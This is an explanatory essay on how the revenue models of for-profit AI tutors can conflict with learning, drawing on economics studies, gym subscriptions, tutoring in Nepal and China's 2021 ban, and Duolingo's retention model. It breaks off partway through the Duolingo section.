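# Addictive AI tutors and the incentives of for-profit education products

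## How AI tutors earn money and how that can conflict with learning

An AI tutor is software that uses artificial intelligence, today usually a language model, to explain a subject, set practice and give feedback. Some companies build AI tutors for teaching, while others sell general chatbots that students use as tutors. Both kinds cost money to run, and how a company earns that money affects what it gains or loses when a learner makes progress.

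A student who is failing algebra might pay $10 a month for an AI tutor. If the tutor teaches her well, she eventually learns to solve the equations herself and cancels, so the company loses a customer. If it instead gives her each answer when she asks, she turns in her homework on time but gets no better at algebra, and she still needs the tutor next month. A company can end up building the second kind of tutor without anyone intending to, if that tutor earns more and its designers choose what increases revenue.

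Human tutors can face the same temptation, but a good one resists it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined mentor whose student keeps coming back with one more coding problem. At some point the mentor stops solving them and talks to the student about practice and persistence. The paper argues that current AI assistants hardly ever stop giving solutions. The mentor is trying to protect productive struggle, which is effortful work on a problem that is hard but within reach, because that work builds skill. The test of whether the student has built that skill is unaided performance, meaning what they can do after the AI is gone, and a good score with the tutor's help is weak evidence of that.

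### What "addictive" can mean

Critics of education apps use "addictive" to mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The industry uses "engagement" to mean how often and how long people use a product, whether or not they pay attention to the material. A student who taps through forty easy questions on the bus counts as highly engaged. Frequent use need not be bad, since learning the piano, for example, takes regular practice. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) repeats a caution that the researcher Kardefelt-Winther gave before ChatGPT existed, against calling frequent use of a technology a problem when people keep control of it and their lives still function.

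Dependence is reliance on the tool that grows or persists while unaided performance stagnates or falls. A dependent learner may use the tutor for only ten minutes a day and feel no craving. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models mathematically how this could happen. If a learner always delegates the same share of the work, her skill settles at a single level. If the share changes with her skill, there can be two stable outcomes, one with sustained learning and one with persistent delegation and lost skill. Her initial skill and reliance determine which one she reaches. The model is simplified and does not describe a measured population, but it suggests why the same tutor could help a strong student and leave a weak one dependent.

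Compulsive use is use that people continue although they want to stop or cut down. This is close to the clinical sense. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) adopts a definition of addiction based on repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm. The survey in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asks people whether they have tried and failed to use the chatbot less, whether they lose sleep over it, and whether they hide their use from family or friends.

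Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists an AI addiction as of 2026, as Chalkidis and Søgaard note, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) finds no consensus definition. In the studies covered by the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, "dependency" sometimes means a behavioural addiction and sometimes just heavy use of a tool people need for daily tasks. Much of the evidence on compulsion comes from companion-like uses. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of 529 people in Chinese online communities in which emotional attachment predicted addiction more than absorption in the activity did. An algebra tutor offers less to get attached to, so for tutors, dependence looks like a likelier danger than compulsive use.

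### What each revenue model rewards

Advertising ties revenue to use most simply, since every further question is another place to put an advertisement. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot company that decides for each query whether to attach one. An answer with an advertisement brings in money at once if the user reads it. An answer without one costs just as much to compute and earns nothing that day, but it makes the user more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The company does best by showing the advertisement whenever the immediate payoff exceeds that long-run value. Advertising therefore rewards a large volume of queries, up to the point where the advertisements drive people away. A student who demands ten answers is worth more to the company than one who takes a single hint and then works alone for twenty minutes.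 This matters now that some general chatbots carry advertising.

A company selling consumer subscriptions earns the same fee whether a learner opens the product once a month or a hundred times, but each session costs it something. Its income depends on retention, the share of subscribers who stay in a given period (the share who leave is called churn). Use matters only so far as it keeps people paying. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, reports that the AI tutors with the best trade-off between learning and cost averaged under $5 a session. That is much less than the $75 an hour it assumes for a human tutor, but it is a lot relative to a $10 monthly fee, so a company charging that fee has reason to prefer a cheaper model or subscribers who use the product less.

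Under a school licence, a school or district buys the tutor for its pupils to use. It typically pays for a year and decides whether to renew based on what its administrators can see. If they look at test results, the company has a reason to teach well, but if they look at a dashboard of minutes and logins, it has a reason to increase those instead. Until renewal approaches, the company may have no financial reason to do either, because a pupil who never logs in costs nothing to serve.

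Payment for results makes some or all of the fee depend on a measured outcome, such as a gain on a test. It comes closer than other ways of charging to paying for learning, but it strictly rewards only the measured result. A supplier can also earn the fee by picking pupils who would have improved anyway or by drilling pupils for the test, so the success of these contracts depends on how they are designed.

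Charging money may itself resolve the conflict between profit and learning. The essay *Why is the EdTech Industry So Damn Soft?* argues that customers who pay a serious sum hold a company to results, whereas a company afraid to charge ends up persuading users that they have learned a lot from little work. That seems right when the payer can see the results. A parent whose child sits an exam in June will know by August whether the tutoring worked, but an adult who studies Spanish for pleasure may not know for years.

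### What a subscriber is worth

The conflict in the algebra example can be measured using lifetime value, the total margin a company expects from a customer before that customer leaves. If a subscription costs $10 a month and serving the student costs $2, the margin is $8 a month. If 5% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscription lasts 1/0.05 = 20 months and a subscriber is worth $8 × 20 = $160. If the company then improves the teaching, so that students reach their goal sooner and 10% leave each month, the average subscription lasts 10 months and the subscriber's value halves to $80.

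Reputation creates an opposing incentive to teach quickly, because students who pass tell other students about the tutor. If word of mouth doubles the number of sign-ups at no extra cost, the faster tutor earns exactly as much as the slower one did.

| | Slower tutor | Faster tutor | Faster tutor, doubled sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly margin per subscriber | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Monthly churn | 5% | 10% | 10% |
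| Average subscription | 20 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Value of one subscriber | $160 | $80 | $80 |
| Sign-ups per month | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Value of one month's sign-ups | $16,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |

The condition "at no extra cost" matters a lot. If the company spends $40 on marketing to win each subscriber, it makes $120 per subscriber with the slower tutor and $40 with the faster one, so the faster tutor would need three times as many sign-ups to match the slower one's profit. Discounting future income narrows the gap, but it stays large. Zhang and colleagues value a permanent subscriber at the monthly margin divided by one minus the discount factor. With churn added, the formula becomes *m* / (1 − *β*(1 − *c*)), where *m* is the margin, *β* the discount factor and *c* the churn rate. At a discount of 1% a month, the two subscribers are worth about $134 and $73 before marketing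 costs.

The example also leaves out the many people who leave because they have given up. Suppose the 5% who leave each month are made up of 1% who reach their goal and 4% who quit in frustration. If a tutor that teaches twice as fast raises the finishers to 2% and also cuts the quitters to 3%, churn stays at 5% and the company loses nothing. A finisher may also start another course with the same company. The conflict is strongest when the goal is finite, most customers reach it, and there is no further course for them to take.

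Economists have studied a close parallel in matchmaking, where a client who finds a partner stops paying. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, analyse when a matchmaker gains from a less effective service that keeps clients paying longer. Two of them describe a case from the recruiting industry in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*. A senior executive complained that the firm's matching technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, and the firm experimented with a less effective version. They do not accuse matchmakers in general of sabotage, since a firm that satisfied nobody would not last. In the 2018 model, competition helps, because thin margins make each retained customer worth less and a better service wins new ones. Patient customers make the problem worse, because they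 will accept a slow service if it is cheap. This last result is a concern for language learning, where many people are in no hurry.

Different pricing could remove much of the problem. If the faster algebra tutor charged $18 a month, the company would again keep $160 per student, and the average student would pay $180 over ten months instead of $200 over twenty. This would suit both sides if the student could tell before buying that the tutor was twice as fast, but usually she cannot. Wu and Padmanabhan suggest commissions or a large fee up front. If the whole course costs $200 up front, the company keeps $180 from a student who needs ten months and $160 from one who needs twenty, so it earns more when students learn faster. But it also keeps nearly all of the $200 from a student who gives up in the first week.

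### When products compete for attention

The arithmetic so far covers only one design choice, the tutor's speed. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) studies another, in which a company makes its product worse but harder to stop using.

In their model, each platform first chooses a level of addictiveness, *d*. The user sees it, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. Giving a platform attention *a* brings her a benefit *u*(*a*, *d*). A higher *d* lowers this benefit at every level of attention, so she has less reason to join, but it raises what she gains from each additional minute, so she stays longer once she has joined. Her attention is limited, and giving it has a downside for her. The platforms are free to use and earn more when they get more attention.

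A product can be worse for its users and still get them to use it more. Ichihashi and Kim's main example is habit, where past use sets a reference point and the user needs more time today to feel as satisfied as before. A tutoring equivalent would be a feature that teaches nothing but makes a missed day unpleasant.

One plotted example uses the benefit 1 − *e*^−(*a*−*d*) and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of attention. With *d* = 0 and a single platform, the user would choose to spend 0.69 units. The solutions for two levels of available attention are as follows.

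| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness chosen | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | one | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.69 | two | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | one | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.00 | two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Competition can make platforms more or less addictive, depending on how much attention is available. When attention is scarce, a lone platform already has all of it and gains nothing from addictive features. With a rival, each platform can take minutes from the other by raising its addictiveness, *d*. Total usage does not grow, and the user ends up worse off. When attention is plentiful, a lone platform raises *d* until the user is barely willing to join. A rival then protects her, because she can drop the more addictive product and still have something to use. The scarce-attention result assumes that a monopolist chooses the less addictive design when it is indifferent, but this assumption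 is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build. If they cost enough, competition raises addictiveness however much attention there is, and the platforms would earn more under a common limit on *d*.

A usage cap, which Ichihashi and Kim call a digital curfew, amounts to moving up the table from 1.00 to 0.69. With one platform, the cap removes the incentive for addictive design, and the user's benefit rises from 0 to 0.15. With two, it reduces addictiveness but doesn't eliminate it, because the platforms still compete for the remaining minutes. A separate limit for each platform could eliminate it. Users won't get the same result by setting their own limits, because no single user's limit changes what a company builds.

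If platforms earn money only from a joining fee that does not depend on attention, they all set addictiveness to zero. Users are not always better off, because they have to pay the fee. Ichihashi and Kim show that when total attention is fixed, users do better with competing platforms that are free and addictive than with competing platforms that charge. Addictive rivals make it more attractive to drop any one platform, so each platform has to leave users with more benefit.

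Students have limited time for homework and many rival AI tutors to choose from, and in the model these are the conditions under which competition does harm. The reassuring result about prices is harder to apply to tutors. In the model, users pay once, on joining, and know how addictive the product is. A monthly subscription has to be renewed, and if people who used the product yesterday are more likely to renew, revenue again depends on attention. Many learners are also children, who may not recognize how addictive a product is. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, adds users who underestimate addictive features. Addictiveness then rises, users are worse off, and the argument for charging a price gets stronger.

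### Paying and not coming

A company that charges a flat fee can profit when people don't use what they have bought, so the assumption so far that companies want people to use their products doesn't always hold. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analyzed three years of daily attendance records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and 80% of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss over a whole membership was about $600 out of $1,400.

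Most of these gym members did not value the freedom to come whenever they liked. Members surveyed expected to make 9.5 visits a month and made about 4.2. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and their cancellation. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control, or about how efficiently they will get through a chore, and so overestimate how often they will come and how promptly they will quit. Pressure from sales staff could also account for most of the pattern.

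This kind of inertia earns sellers a lot of money. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment-card records to study months in which a card was replaced and the customer had to renew actively. Cancellations jump in those months, to about four times the normal rate according to Klopack's *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia*. *Selling Subscriptions* estimates from such patterns that obstacles to cancelling, including ordinary forgetfulness, roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of initial subscribers. A company can add to these obstacles with a dark pattern, such as a hidden cancellation page. Dark patterns are interfaces designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

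Learning, like exercise, requires effort now for a benefit later, so the same overconfidence is likely. In the algebra example, a subscriber who never opens the tutor yields $10 a month, compared with $8 from an active student. She is therefore still worth $160 if her monthly chance of cancelling is 6.25% rather than 5%. If serving an active student costs $5 a month, the idle subscriber is worth more at any monthly cancellation rate below 10%. A subscription company can thus make money from idle subscribers as well as from learners who cannot stop using the tutor, and the gym evidence suggests the idle ones may be numerous.

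Self-control also matters during a study session. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can do a task alone, and learn from it, or hand it to an AI. In the model, resisting a quick reward takes effort that grows with the square of the reward passed up. If the best quick reward is 0.4 without AI and 0.8 with it, the effort of resisting rises from 0.16 to 0.64 for someone doing slow work with no immediate reward, even if she never uses the AI. Having the AI available can therefore push her from the long project to a short one. This explains why an answer button next to an exercise can do harm even though the student is free to ignore it. The model can also produce the opposite result, where AI leads a person to build skills she otherwise wouldn't have, and it does not distinguish a tutor that gives hints from one that gives answers.

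### Four claims to test

The worry about for-profit AI tutors depends on a chain of four claims. Each could be false even if the others are true, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

1. Revenue rewards use. Under advertising this is nearly true by definition. Under a subscription it holds only if people who use the product more also stay longer, and by enough to cover the cost of serving them. The gym members are a warning against taking that for granted.

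2. Companies optimise for use. A company may have an incentive and not act on it. What counts as evidence is which numbers its staff try to move when they test a change. Learning takes months to show and minutes of practice are available the same evening, so there is a standing temptation to steer by a proxy metric, a quantity that a company can measure daily and optimises in place of the thing it wants. Duolingo's daily-use figures are a prominent example. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to encourage people to disengage. That is an argument about motive, and it leaves open what product teams do.

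3. Designs that raise use differ from designs that teach. Practice is a kind of use, so the two may coincide. In a trial of an AI tutoring platform for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that each additional question a pupil answered went with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, after adjustment for earlier attainment. Keener pupils answer more questions, so this cannot show that the questions caused the marks. It does fit the possibility that a tutor which gets pupils to practise more is simply a better tutor. Ichihashi and Kim consider that case as well: if a feature raises both the pull of a product and its value to the user, competition over such features improves quality.

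4. Such designs leave learners worse off unaided. Here there are already experiments, and they disagree. Liu and colleagues gave online participants fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had the solutions to hand, and then took the assistant away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification 76%, though participants chose for themselves how to use it. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and nothing depended on the score. A fall also appears at much larger scale in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses data from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform. Students' odds of success on randomly assigned questions testing what they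 had retained fell by a cumulative 25% after generative AI arrived, but the data do not record who used AI. Against this, *StudentBench* found AI tutoring as good as human tutoring for the GRE, and in a randomised experiment with undergraduates, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised learning, with a smaller gain still there a week later. Much may depend on whether the product is a guarded tutor, designed to withhold full answers and give hints or questions instead. Much may also depend on the student. In the model that accompanies the undergraduate experiment, the students likeliest to let the AI write the essay are those who place the least value on learning.

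## For-profit tutoring before AI: Nepal and China

Paid tutoring is much older than AI, and Nepal and China provide evidence on the incentives behind it. In Nepal, schoolteachers sold extra lessons to their own pupils, and an economist studied what happened to their regular classes. China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in 2021, and its experience shows what families and companies do when profiting from tutoring becomes illegal.

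### Nepal: teachers who tutor their own pupils

*Incentives to teach badly* (Jayachandran, 2014) examines a common arrangement in developing countries, where schools offer paid tutoring to their own students. Teachers earn a fee for the tutoring on top of their salary. Some students will pay to learn what wasn't covered in class, so teachers have a reason to leave material out.

Suppose a teacher has 40 pupils and charges $5 a month for tutoring. If she covers the whole syllabus in class, 8 pupils pay for extra help and she earns $40 on top of her salary. If she covers three quarters of it, 20 pupils pay and she earns $100, while working less during the day. Twelve of those 20 are now paying for material they used to get free, and the 20 who don't pay never learn it.

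A teacher who covers a share *s* of the syllabus ends up with *w* + *p* × *n*(*s*) − *c*(*s*), where *w* is her salary, *p* the price of tutoring, *n*(*s*) the number of pupils who sign up and *c*(*s*) the effort of teaching. Without tutoring, her only reason to cover less is to save effort. With tutoring, each extra topic she teaches in class also loses her customers, because *n* falls as *s* rises. This incentive to cover less is weaker if other people sell tutoring too. If outside tutors win three quarters of the business however much she covers, covering less raises her tutoring income from $10 to $25, a gain of $15 instead of $60. This may help explain why Jayachandran suggests lowering the barriers for outside tutors, as well as discouraging teachers from tutoring their own pupils.

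Jayachandran tested the idea with survey data and test scores from Nepal. Accountability Initiative's *Is the ban on private tutoring by school teachers justified?* (2013) summarises an earlier version of the study. Pupils had to pass a national exam at the end of grade 10 to continue their education. Tutoring was common in mathematics, science and English, where pass rates were low. Few tutors came from outside the schools.

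Schools that offer tutoring may differ in other ways from schools that don't, so comparing them directly would not isolate the effect of tutoring. Jayachandran used private schools as a benchmark because they can lose pupils if their lessons get worse, so their teachers presumably have less freedom to hold material back. Relative to that benchmark, offering tutoring made government teachers 7.1 percentage points less likely to teach for the whole class period and lowered the pass rate in government schools by 10 points. In the published version, Jayachandran concludes more cautiously that exam performance "appears to suffer" among students who were unlikely to enrol in tutoring. Household wealth was the strongest predictor of enrolment, so the pupils who lose out are probably the poorest.

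The benchmark removes only the differences that are the same in government and private schools. Some government schools may have bad teachers for reasons unrelated to tutoring. Parents there will want more tutoring and the school will offer it, so the bad teaching would cause the tutoring rather than result from it. If private schools have fewer such teachers, the comparison will wrongly attribute the effects of bad teaching to tutoring. A 10-point fall in the pass rate also looks large next to a 7-point fall in the chance of a full lesson, although teachers can teach less without ending a lesson early, for example by skipping the hardest topics.

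Pupils who pay for tuition may not object when ordinary lessons are poor, as *Breaking free of the tuition trap*, a 2023 column in The Kathmandu Post, points out. This leaves the pupils who rely on school to complain alone. The column also describes a 2018 study by Khim Raj Subedi, which found that private tuition encouraged rote learning and discouraged students from trusting their own understanding. That sounds a lot like dependence, though a newspaper's summary of a study is weak evidence for it.

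Paid tutoring does not always involve this conflict. *Low-Fee Private Tuition Providers in Developing Countries* (2022) studied two neighbourhoods of Rawalpindi and Islamabad and found that the low-fee tutors were not government teachers selling afternoon lessons to children from their own schools, so they had no way to make those children's school lessons worse. India's Right to Education Act bans teachers from giving any private tuition, but Accountability Initiative questions how well officials enforce the ban.

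### What carries over to software

Like the Nepali teacher, an AI tutor can influence how much help a pupil will need next. A chatbot that gives the answer leaves the pupil unable to do the next problem, much as a teacher does by skipping a topic. Neither the teacher nor the company selling the AI tutor immediately earns more when the pupil learns, and the company may later earn less, as the lifetime-value example showed.

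However, the teacher's pupils can't choose someone else for their school lessons, and she controls both the free lesson and the paid one. An app has competitors, and it can't make the school's lessons worse. The closest equivalent is a company with a free version and a paid version, which gains if the free one teaches a little less than students need. Students can switch to another company's free version, but this protects them less if, as with the algebra tutors, they can't tell in advance which one teaches better.

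The Nepali teacher profits by giving too little help during the lesson, whereas an AI tutor is more likely to profit by giving too much. A rule written for such teachers that required full explanations on request would make AI tutoring worse, because it would rule out guarded tutors.

### China's 2021 rules

By 2019 tutoring for Chinese schoolchildren was an industry worth about $100 billion. On 24 July 2021 the central authorities issued a guideline that became known as "double reduction" because it aimed to cut both homework and tutoring. China Daily's *New guideline set to reduce homework, tutoring burden on students* (2021) reported that the government had set a three-year deadline for a significant reduction. The government also wanted to curb what it called the "disorderly expansion of capital" in education, according to Bloomberg's *China’s $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning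 Black Market* (2023).

*Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules, which apply mainly to grades 1 to 9, the years of compulsory schooling. Schools may set no homework in grades 1 and 2, at most an hour a day in grades 3 to 6, and at most 90 minutes in grades 7 to 9. Local governments may not license new companies to tutor these pupils in academic subjects, and existing companies had to become non-profit. Tutors may not hold academic classes at weekends or in the holidays, and in-person classes on weekdays must end by 8:30 p.m. The rules also ban advertising and stop tutoring companies from raising money on financial markets.

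WilmerHale's *China Releases "Double Reduction" Policy in Education Sector* (2021) notes that the government would also guide the fees for academic courses. A tutoring company can charge no more than three months' fees, or 5,000 yuan, in advance. This cap limits how much a company can collect from a pupil who soon stops coming. The New England gyms made much of their money from members who did the same.

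The government left some large gaps in its restrictions. Art, music, sport and computing count as non-academic, so companies can still teach them for profit. Companies that tutor senior high school pupils also escaped most of the rules. As of March 2025, more than 6,000 of these companies were operating, over 2,000 of them for profit.

Share prices of the leading tutoring companies fell by about 60% on the day of the announcement. TAL Education, one of the largest, stopped teaching academic subjects to grades 1 to 9 in mainland China by the end of 2021, and its revenue fell by 76.8% in the following financial year. Its rival New Oriental lost 90% of its market value and laid off 60,000 people, according to its founder's summary of 2021 (quoted in Zhong, *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*).

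Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, estimated the wider damage by comparing cities with more and fewer school-age children, since cities with more children had bigger tutoring markets to lose. They put the loss at over three million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. Although the government wanted to encourage companies teaching arts and sports, these shrank too, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business.

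A year after the announcement, the number of registered academic tutoring companies had fallen by more than 90%, but this may exaggerate how much tutoring disappeared. Liu and colleagues also counted tutoring centres on a popular Chinese map app and found little reduction over the same period. The map count doesn't show what the centres were teaching, so some may have switched to permitted subjects and others may have carried on without a licence.

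### What families did

Researchers disagree about whether families bought less tutoring. The best evidence that they did comes from Wei (2024), *减负政策的短期效果评估*, which evaluates the policy's short-term effects. Wei used four rounds of a national household survey run by Peking University's education finance institute. Because of Covid-19, some families answered the 2021 round in the summer of 2021, before the rules took hold, and the rest answered a year later.

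The first two columns of figures below are Wei's averages for all primary and secondary pupils surveyed, including those who had no tutoring. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough figure per tutored pupil.

| When surveyed | Pupils with academic tutoring | Average spending per pupil (yuan) | Spending per tutored pupil (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.0% | 2,256 | 5,900 |
| 2019 | 24.3% | 2,022 | 8,300 |
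| Summer 2021 | 24.3% | 2,454 | 10,100 |
| Summer 2022 | 17.4% | 1,508 | 8,700 |
| 2023 | 13.7% | 1,625 | 11,900 |

The share of pupils in China with a tutor nearly halved between the summer of 2021 and 2023. It had already dropped by more than a third between 2017 and 2019, when the government ran an earlier campaign against tutoring companies, so the 2021 ban can't account for the whole decline since 2017. Pupils who kept a tutor were spending more by 2023 than before the ban.

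Wei tried to isolate the effect of the rules in two ways. Matching similar families from the two halves of the 2021 round showed a fall of 8.1 percentage points in academic tutoring, and comparing changes over time across all four rounds showed a fall of 6.2 points. Only families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income cut back by a statistically significant amount. Wei acknowledges that both methods are imperfect. Lockdowns in 2022 could also have kept children away from tutors, and parents may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer about lessons that had become illegal.

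Pang, Xue and Xiao (2024), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, also found that academic tutoring and spending on it fell, this time among families of middle and low social status. They too found no significant change among families of high status.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the average family. In late 2023 they surveyed about 10,000 mothers online and asked them to recall each year since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the rules by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned things like undercover visits, blacklists and violations. In cities with stricter enforcement, pupils became 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring than pupils in the least strict cities, and families spent 18% to 62% more on it. The increase came mainly from individual tutoring. Liu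 and colleagues think the rules made parents anxious, and that parents turned to the kind of tutoring officials found hardest to police.

A city with a lot of illegal tutoring will also produce a lot of reports about violations, so this measure of enforcement may partly reflect the tutoring it is supposed to explain. The method also compares cities with each other, so it could show more tutoring in strict cities even if tutoring fell nationwide. That can't fully reconcile the studies, because tutoring also rose over time among the mothers' children. Still, Wei's survey is the better guide to the national trend, because it used a national household sample and asked about tutoring as the years went by, instead of relying on an online panel and memories going back four years.

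The effect on learning is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues found that the rules had no average effect on a child's rank in class, but that children from the poorest quarter of families fell in rank. Their parents did not buy more tutoring, but spent more time helping with schoolwork. These results suggest that poor children did worse relative to their classmates. They don't show whether pupils as a whole learned more or less after 2021, because the average rank would stay the same even if every child learned less.

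The policy may have brought some pupils relief. *The Mental Health Costs of Shadow Education* reports that adolescents spent less time in tutoring after 2021 and scored better on measures of depression, although the pandemic makes it hard to tell why.

Most of the surviving tutors were working underground, at prices that some families could not afford, according to South China Morning Post's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs*. The education ministry said that legal spending on academic tutoring had fallen by 40%, but it also admitted to a problem with disguised classes, according to China Daily's *Gains made in reducing school stress*. The 40% figure leaves out lessons that parents bought illegally.

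### From tutoring centres to AI tablets

The large companies needed something they could legally sell, so New Oriental and TAL both announced that they would move into other kinds of teaching. The Australian Department of Education gives English lessons for college students as an example. TAL also moved into learning tablets, which come loaded with courses and, increasingly, an AI tutor.

Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) reports that Chinese consumer spending on educational devices doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023, and was projected to reach 69.1 billion in 2026. In 2025, Chinese retailers sold 6.3 million learning tablets for 19.9 billion yuan, or about 3,150 yuan each (roughly $465). The same article reports that families shifted spending from tutoring centres to learning at home, without spending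 less on education overall.

TAL's newest tablets, the T6 series, went on sale in July 2026. According to *TAL Education Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (Bannon, 2026), they include an AI companion that guides a child through recorded courses, answers questions, diagnoses weak points and draws up study plans. The company told investors that more than two million of its devices, about 80% of the total, were in use each week, and that children used them for about an hour a day.

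An hour a day is also the most homework that Chinese schools may now set in grades 3 to 6. Children may do some of that homework on the tablet, so the two hours may overlap. But the government meant to free children's evenings, and a device that fills an hour of them works against that aim. The usage figures don't measure what a child can do without the tablet.

TAL has recovered, only partly because of its devices. In-person courses under the name Peiyou are still its largest source of revenue, with more than 600 learning centres and retention above 80%. Revenue rose 33.7% to $3.01 billion in the financial year that ended in February 2026, according to *好未来教育*, DoNews' Chinese news page on the company. *好未来2027财年第二季度净收入9.95亿美元，同比增长15.5%* (Yang, 2026) reports that revenue in the quarter to the end of August 2026 rose 15.5% from a year earlier to $995 million. Operating profit more than doubled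 to $236 million, but the company made a net loss.

The 2021 restrictions barely affect these tablets. They regulate organisations that run classes, so a child can still open a recorded mathematics course at nine o'clock on a Sunday evening. The guideline did address software on one point, barring online tutoring companies from offering tools that find the answer to a photographed homework question, on the grounds that such tools make pupils' thinking lazy. China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, also require providers of publicly available services to guard against minors becoming over-reliant on or addicted to them. On a plain reading, that covers an AI companion that answers children's questions. But the duty is general and doesn't require a company to test what children can do unaided.

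### Whether the ban removed the incentive

Companies can no longer legally profit from tutoring younger pupils in academic subjects, so the ban removed much of their incentive to keep those pupils paying. Other sellers, whose incentives differ, met part of the demand.

A private tutor who charges by the hour earns more the longer a pupil needs lessons, just as the closed companies did. If the lessons are illegal, parents also have nowhere to complain. A tablet maker earns most of its money from a device on the day of sale, so it gains less from keeping a child dependent. Its incentive is instead to sell parents a device that looks impressive in the shop but that the child soon abandons. TAL's 80% weekly use suggests that most of its devices have not been abandoned so far.

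Much of the demand came from competition between pupils rather than from the companies selling tutoring. Chinese pupils compete for a limited number of places in academic senior high schools, so when a tutor helps one pupil overtake another, the second pupil's parents have a new reason to hire a tutor. A student who hires a tutor to learn algebra cancels after mastering it, but good teaching doesn't end the demand for exam preparation. A company selling exam preparation therefore loses less business by teaching well, and the competition remains if the government closes the company.

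That competition can also move outside tutoring. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a study of cram schools and housing in Seoul, cites research showing that China's restrictions raised property prices in districts with good schools. It also cites a study finding that curfews on tutoring centres in South Korea reduced neither the hours pupils spent in tutoring nor what their families paid for it.

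## Duolingo: a learning app optimised for daily use

Chinese parents often buy tutoring because other people's children have it. Few people learn a language on an app to compete with classmates, so the app needs another way to bring them back each day. Duolingo, a Pittsburgh company whose app teaches languages and, more recently, mathematics, music and chess, has worked on this problem for years. Its staff have publicly described their methods, and the company has also had to report to investors every quarter since it went public in 2021.

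Anyone can use the app free, with advertisements and some limits. A subscription called Super Duolingo removes both. Subscriptions made up 86% of the $1.16 billion that customers and advertisers paid in 2025, based on figures in Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026). About 9% of monthly users were paying in the second quarter of 2026. The rest see advertisements, may subscribe later, and tell their friends about the app. As of early 2023, Duolingo got about 80% of its users without paid marketing. A free user is therefore worth little on the first day and more the longer she stays, so the company has a strong reason to retain her.

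### From a growth target to one number

By mid-2018 the number of daily Duolingo users was growing by less than 10% a year, and investors were anxious for revenue. *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, by Mazal, the head of product at the time, describes what his team tried. They first copied a feature from Gardenscapes, a puzzle game, by giving learners a limited number of chances to answer before they had to restart a lesson. This had no effect on retention. They then offered a free month's subscription to people who referred a friend, which increased the number of new users by only 3%, partly because the most enthusiastic users already had subscriptions.

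The company then built what it calls the growth model, which assigns everyone who has ever used the app to one of seven states each day.

| State | When the person used the app |
|---|---|
| New | Today, for the first time |
| Current | Today and at least once in the past week |
| Reactivated | Today, after an absence of more than a week but less than a month |
| Resurrected | Today, after an absence of a month or more |
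| At-risk weekly | In the past week, but not today |
| At-risk monthly | In the past month, but not in the past week |
| Dormant | Not for at least a month |

The first four states add up to the day's users. The company tracks the share of people who move from each state to another overnight, and uses those shares to predict tomorrow's numbers. Tomorrow's current users, for example, are the current, new, reactivated and resurrected users from today who return tomorrow, plus people who skipped today but used the app earlier in the week and come back tomorrow. The share of current users who return the next day is the current user retention rate, or CURR.

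To find out which rate mattered most, the team simulated raising each one slightly while holding the others constant. Duolingo describes increases of 2% a month, whereas Mazal remembers 2% a quarter for three years. The quarterly figure is more plausible over three years, because 36 monthly increases would double CURR, which was probably well above 50% already and cannot exceed 100%. In both accounts, raising CURR increased daily users the most, and by Mazal's figures it had five times the effect of the next best rate.

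A simplified example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people try an app each day, 40% of them return the next day, and from then on 80% of regular users return each day. If nobody who leaves ever comes back, the app gains 400 regular users a day and loses 20% of those it has, so their number settles at 2,000.

| Change | Regular users | All daily users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| New arrivals up 2%, to 1,020 | 2,040 | 3,060 |
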